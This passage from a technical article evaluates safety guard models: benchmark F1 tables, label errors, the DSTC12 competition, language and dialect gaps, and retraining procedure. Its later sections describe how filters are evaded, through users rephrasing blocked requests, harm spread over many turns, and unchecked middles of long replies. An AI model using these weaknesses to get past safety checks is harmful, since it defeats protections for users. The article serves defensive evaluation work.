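| BeaverTails | Alpaca 7B, an early open chatbot | Crowdworkers | 3,021 | 57.4% | 72.9 |
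| SafeRLHF | Models of the Llama family | People | 5,978 | 55.2% | 71.1 |
| HarmBench | Many models, given harmful requests | People | 400 | 50.0% | 66.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Mistral 7B | People, with a jury of language models for the replies | 813 | 48.5% | 65.3 |
| XSTest responses | Several models, given prompts that often only sound risky | WildGuard's developers | 446 | 17.5% | 29.8 |
| WildGuardTest | Several models, given ordinary and adversarial prompts | People | 1,689 | 16.7% | 28.6 |

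An F1 of 70 is therefore poor on BeaverTails but respectable on WildGuardTest. Results reported under the same test name can also come from different samples. Liu and colleagues tested on 602 HarmBench replies and 2,000 from SafeRLHF, so their results are not directly comparable with those of Lenin and colleagues.

### Comparing recent guard models

The next table gives F1 on bad replies, again on a scale of 100, for guard models from 2025 and 2026.

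| Guard model | Year | Parameters (billions) | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 63.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 2025 | 7 | 71.1 | 63.3 | 79.5 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 77.9 | 72.9 |
| NemoGuard | 2025 | 8 | 81.4 | 57.6 | 78.5 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
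| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | 21 | 88.2 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 93.8 | 75.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 2025 | 8 | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 86.1 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 2026 | 4 | 85.3 | 63.2 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| Shieldstral | 2026 | 3 | 87.0 | 62.0 | 85.0 | 93.5 | 87.2 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 2026 | 0.8 | 96.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 71.9 | 83.6 |

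Lenin and colleagues compiled these scores but tested only HaloGuard 2.0 themselves. They copied the other rows from the reports on Qwen3Guard and Shieldstral, so the developers of three competing products supplied all the numbers. The comparison table that Zaratiana and colleagues published for GLiGuard uses the same copied figures for the older models, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

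HaloGuard 2.0 leads Qwen3Guard by 0.06 points, which is too small to be meaningful. HaloGuard's developers had also used errors on these benchmarks to decide what to add to its training data. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports how much scores vary when a guard model repeats the same test. The standard deviation was below one point on all six benchmarks for GuardReasoner, but ranged from 5 to 11 points for ShieldGemma.

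#### Why one guard model can score 89 and 43

Llama Guard 4 scores 88.9 on XSTest and 42.5 on SafeRLHF. If it raised no false alarms on SafeRLHF, a score of 42.5 would mean it found only 27% of the bad replies. A detector that flagged everything would have scored much higher.

The most likely reason is that Llama Guard looks for a fixed list of hazards, while SafeRLHF's annotators worked from a different list. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes the categories in existing datasets and models as often incompatible, so it compares only overall safe or unsafe verdicts. This avoids mismatched category names, but a detector is still marked wrong when a reply is unsafe under one list and safe under the other.

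Training data also affects a detector's scores. NemoGuard has the highest score in the table on Aegis 2.0, and NVIDIA developed both. GuardReasoner and REALGUARD trained on data that includes the training portions of BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, so they learned from examples with the same style and policy as those datasets' tests.

How a team runs a guard model can also change its score. When Liu and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 81.3 on replies and 76.5 on prompts. Counting them as safe lowered the reply score to 79.1 but raised the prompt score to 83.7. Two reports gave the same version of ShieldGemma F1 scores of 46.8 and 31.8 on a multilingual benchmark, though they used slightly different samples.

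The column for the benchmark most like the planned application is more useful to a developer than the average. If no benchmark has a similar policy, a few hundred labelled replies from the application are a better guide than the whole table.

### Wrong labels and different policies

When a detector disagrees with a benchmark, the benchmark may be wrong. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0 and compared each with their written rules:

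- 66.6% were genuine mistakes by the detector.
- 19.4% were wrong labels in the benchmark.
- 18.1% were disagreements over policy.

The shares add up to 104.1% because some errors had two causes.

The team found about 600 wrong labels, roughly 5% of all the labels in the six benchmarks. The real number is probably higher, because the team examined only replies where the detector and the benchmark disagreed, so it would have missed any dangerous reply that both labeled safe. Correcting only the disagreements would overstate the detector's accuracy, because each correction turns an error into a success. A fair audit also has to recheck a random sample of the replies where the two agreed.

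The result also depends on the reviewers' policy. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a general detector of AI misbehaviour on 24 benchmarks and attributed only 79 of 311 reviewed errors (25%) to the detector itself. It attributed another 135 to faulty labels or scoring and 75 to disputes about what the benchmark should measure, and left 22 unclassified. Shares of 25% and 66.6% are too far apart to support any general rule about how many errors are genuine. The two detectors had different tasks, and the people behind each had a reason to blame the benchmark.

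Wrong labels and policy disagreements can be hard to tell apart. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a reply that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes, and that a benchmark had labelled safe. It counts the label as wrong because the reply breaks a published rule against presenting false information as fact, but the label would have been right under a policy that covered only crime, violence and hate. Similarly, Lenin and colleagues left out a benchmark of insults and slurs because their rules treat an insulting reply as safe if it gives no harmful help.

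Relabelling everything under one policy helps, but it is a lot of work. Mo and colleagues had three language models label each of their 32,460 items, and accepted the labels only if all three matched on both whether the item was harmful and the kind of harm. The labels differed for 12,327 items (38%), which people then had to settle. Many of these labels may have differed only in the kind of harm.

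### The DSTC12 safety task

A shared competition avoids some of these problems, because the organisers give everyone the same test and keep the answers secret. The twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12), part of a recurring competition for dialogue researchers, included a task on detecting unsafe replies. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the task and its results.

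Teams had to score replies as safe or unsafe under a policy with seven kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. They could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. For training, the organisers supplied Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, the dialogues from Build it Break it Fix it, and PROSOCIALDIALOG, along with machine translations into seven languages.

The test had two parts:

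- **Multilingual.** This part had 552 English examples, with translations. Some came from an existing dataset of generated dialogues. For the others, eight open models answered harmful questions that made sense only in light of earlier messages.
- **Cultural.** This part had 437 replies to questions involving customs and laws from 50 countries. GPT-4o judged whether each reply broke the relevant norm, and one person checked the labels.

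The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad reply scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5. The organisers' baseline was the smallest Llama Guard 3 model, which has 1 billion parameters. Each reply's score was the probability that the model's verdict would begin with "unsafe".

| System | Multilingual | Cultural | Official average |
|---|---|---|---|
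| Team 3 | 0.965 | 0.483 | 0.905 |
| Team 2 | 0.852 | 0.483 | 0.808 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.810 | 0.513 | 0.777 |

Team 3 seems to have fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 on the training data, while Team 2 wrote instructions for an existing model. The multilingual result shows that a detector trained on old collections of bad replies can still be useful, even on replies from newer chatbots. But only two teams entered, so the ranking is weak evidence of which methods are best.

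All three systems did no better than guessing on the cultural test. This is hard to see in the official average because each language counted as much as the whole cultural part. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the teams' models forget something that Llama Guard knew. But a gap of 0.03 on only 437 replies could easily be chance, and Llama Guard's score is no evidence that it knew anything useful here. A simpler explanation is that a policy about violence and hate gives a detector no information about which gifts are insulting in a particular country. The labels may also be unreliable, since one person can hardly know the customs of 50 countries.

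DSTC12 also had a task on rating the quality of whole conversations. The best system's scores had an average correlation of only 0.17 with people's ratings across ten qualities, and the correlation for relevance was 0.23. All the automatic systems favoured Mistral's chatbot, which people ranked much lower. Detecting dull or irrelevant conversation may now be harder than detecting obvious harm.

### Other languages

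Guard models usually work best in English. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested 20 of them in Southeast Asian languages. For prompts, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 5.4 to 6.1 points lower than in English, depending on the test set. The gap can be larger for replies. Llama Guard 4 scored 88.1 in English but 77.2 in the other languages on one set of replies, and 60.9 versus 53.6 on another.

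The multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 gives a cleaner comparison, because its test uses the same conversations in 17 languages. It missed 4.6% of the bad replies in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. It also raised more false alarms in Hindi, 12.8% compared with 4.7% in English, so changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

The best remedy so far is to train on data in the languages the system will serve. Team 3's success at DSTC12 supports this, as does *IndicGuard* (2026), which reports that detectors trained on local data were more robust in Indian languages. But data translated from English doesn't cover local customs or local kinds of harm, and translation can change whether a reply is safe. The DSTC12 organisers found such errors in their first test translations, made by GPT-4o mini, and had the larger GPT-4o redo them. Developers therefore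 need to have speakers of each language check at least the test set, and to report misses and false alarms for each language.

Messages that mix two languages are another gap. Each of HaloGuard's training examples is in a single language, so Lenin and colleagues warn that it covers mixed messages only partly.

### Dialects and identity groups

A detector can treat a way of speaking, or the mere mention of a group, as a sign of harm. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many messages that argued against hate and missed hate that used coded language.

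Some recent guard models have a similar problem. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared how often three of them flagged sentences from the web that mention transgender or cisgender people.

| Guard model | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

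These rates are far higher than a chatbot's users would experience, because the comparison used sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged. The sentences in the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how many come from pornographic sites. Two annotators who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. However, they were deciding whether to remove text from a training collection, not whether a chatbot should say it.

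Detectors can also make more mistakes on some dialects than on others. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that one filter for image generators was 28 percentage points more likely to block harmless prompts in Chicano English than in standard American English. Training only on standard English sharply lowered accuracy for the worst-served dialect, and training on equal amounts of each dialect restored it. That experiment used prompts for images, but balanced data is the obvious thing to try for chatbot replies too.

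Adding an explanation to the policy takes less effort but seems to work less well. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and the older Perspective API on 300 social media posts containing slurs. Members of the targeted communities had labelled the posts as derogatory or *reclaimed* (used with pride or affection within the group). No system's labels reliably matched the community's, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions of the two uses to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their verdicts.

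The most direct test uses pairs of replies that differ only in the group they mention or the dialect they use. If replacing "cisgender" with "transgender" in a harmless reply changes the detector's verdict, the detector is at fault. Developers can then add both harmless and harmful training examples that mention each group, so that the mention no longer predicts the label.

### Harm spread over many turns

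A conversation can be dangerous even when no single message in it looks bad. A user might ask for the pieces of a harmful plan one at a time, or gradually persuade a chatbot to support a delusion. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that safety tests mostly score one prompt and one reply, so they do not measure how risk builds up over several messages.

The multilingual part of DSTC12 roughly measures a simpler version of the problem. In about 40% of its English examples, the user's last question was harmful, but its meaning depended on earlier messages. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.810 on the whole multilingual part, and the best team scored 0.965. Mendonça and colleagues give no separate scores for the examples that depended on earlier messages, so it is unclear how much harder they were than the rest.

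The first remedy is to give the detector the whole conversation, if it fits within the model's input limit. The training data should also include conversations in which harm develops slowly, and harmless ones of the same length and subject. Without the harmless ones, the detector may learn to treat long conversations about medicines as dangerous.

A single long reply can cause a similar problem. HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, and for longer replies it scores one stretch from the beginning and one from the end. Together, these cover about twice the training length, so the middle of a very long reply can still go unchecked.

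### Replies from newer models

Many benchmark replies come from chatbots that are several generations old. Alpaca answered most harmful questions briefly and directly, whereas a current model may write several pages, refuse part of a request, or include warnings beside a dangerous step. A direct test of whether this difference affects detectors would have old and new chatbots answer the same prompts and have people label both sets of replies. Few such tests exist, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

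*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compares Llama Guard with a judge based on DeepSeek on 400 replies to harmful requests, all from a reasoning model that had received extra safety training. The two agreed on 361 replies, or 90%, but the DeepSeek judge confirmed only 36 of the 62 that Llama Guard flagged. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at 0.59.

The extra safety training does not seem to have made Llama Guard's flags less reliable. In 252 cases, Llama Guard flagged the model's reply before the training but not after it. The other judge agreed with 58–60% of those earlier flags, about the same share as for later flags. Neither judge is human, so the study can't show which was right when they disagreed.

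Detectors also have difficulty with models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the reasoning may discuss a harmful request at length before the model decides to refuse. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard 2.0 only on final replies and say that covering such reasoning would require new training data. An application that displays or stores a model's reasoning needs a detector tested on such text.

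The practical remedy is to retest the detector whenever the chatbot changes. A few hundred labelled replies from the new version, including replies to prompts the old version answered badly, are enough to check whether the detector's threshold and training data still suit the chatbot.

### Users who adapt to the filter

People who want a blocked reply will rephrase their requests until something works, and they share what they learn. A public benchmark contains only past attempts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models on public prompts and on new ones, and reports that one model's accuracy was 57 percentage points lower on the new prompts. It suggests that the model may have overfitted to public data or even been trained on the test prompts.

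*CourtGuard* includes a test with nine styles of attack and labels checked by people. F1 ranged from 0.06 for one version of ShieldGemma to 0.90 for both gpt-oss-safeguard and CourtGuard, with Llama Guard 4 at 0.78. CourtGuard has language models debate a reply using a written policy. The labels followed the same policy, which was in the instructions for both CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard and gave them an advantage. CourtGuard is slower because several models must write arguments before it reaches a verdict.

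No fixed detector can solve this problem, so the best known defence is to keep attacking the system and updating it. Astroware, which makes HaloGuard, attacks its detectors every week with both the prompt and reply checks running, and records which check should have stopped each successful attack. Developers also need to keep some test cases private, because any public test may end up in someone's training data.

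### Collecting missed cases and retraining

False alarms are easy to collect because they are among the flagged replies, but misses are harder to find. User complaints reveal some misses, but See and Manning found that users objected to only 8 of 53 faulty replies. Developers therefore have to search for the rest among the replies that the detector passed.

Random sampling alone is an inefficient way to find the bad replies a detector misses. Suppose a detector passes a million replies, of which 10,000 scored just below the threshold and 990,000 scored much lower. Annotators label 500 from each group and find 25 bad replies in the first and none in the second. The first result suggests about 500 bad replies in that group. The second is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.6% (the usual 95% limit is three divided by the sample size), or nearly 6,000 missed replies. Sampling near the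 threshold supplies more training examples, but only a large sample of the low-scoring replies can show that few of them are bad.

A sound procedure has these steps:

1. Sample replies from every range of scores, and add complaints and successful attacks.
2. Have people label them under the written policy without seeing the detector's score.
3. Separate the detector's real mistakes from wrong labels and unclear rules. Correct the labels, and rewrite the rules where necessary.
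4. Divide the real mistakes into a training part and a locked test part. Keep similar cases together, so that two versions of the same trick don't end up on both sides.
5. Sort the training part by type of mistake, and create new matched pairs of each type.
6. Retrain, then compare the old and new detectors on the locked cases, the earlier tests and a fresh sample of ordinary traffic.
7. Choose the threshold again, because retraining can change what a score means.

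Step 6 includes the earlier tests because training a detector on new kinds of bad replies can make it worse at catching earlier kinds. Mo and colleagues simulated five kinds of threat arriving one after another. Their method, which adds a small separate detector for each new kind and leaves existing detectors unchanged, preserved the ability to identify earlier kinds better than fine-tuning a single guard model on each new kind. After each addition, a *router*, a model that decides which detectors should examine an item, needs only a brief update. But if the router makes a mistake, an item may never reach the right detector.

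Step 4 guards against fitting the detector to the test. If developers read the test errors, write new training replies to correct them and run the same test again, the score will rise even if the detector improves only on the kinds of case they corrected. Lenin and colleagues did this with both versions of HaloGuard 2.0.

Even a locked test becomes less reliable if developers consult it often enough, because they will keep the versions that happen to do well on it. The DSTC12 organisers limited each team to five attempts and hid the rankings until the end. A company can similarly limit its own attempts, and replace the locked cases with newly collected ones after each major release.
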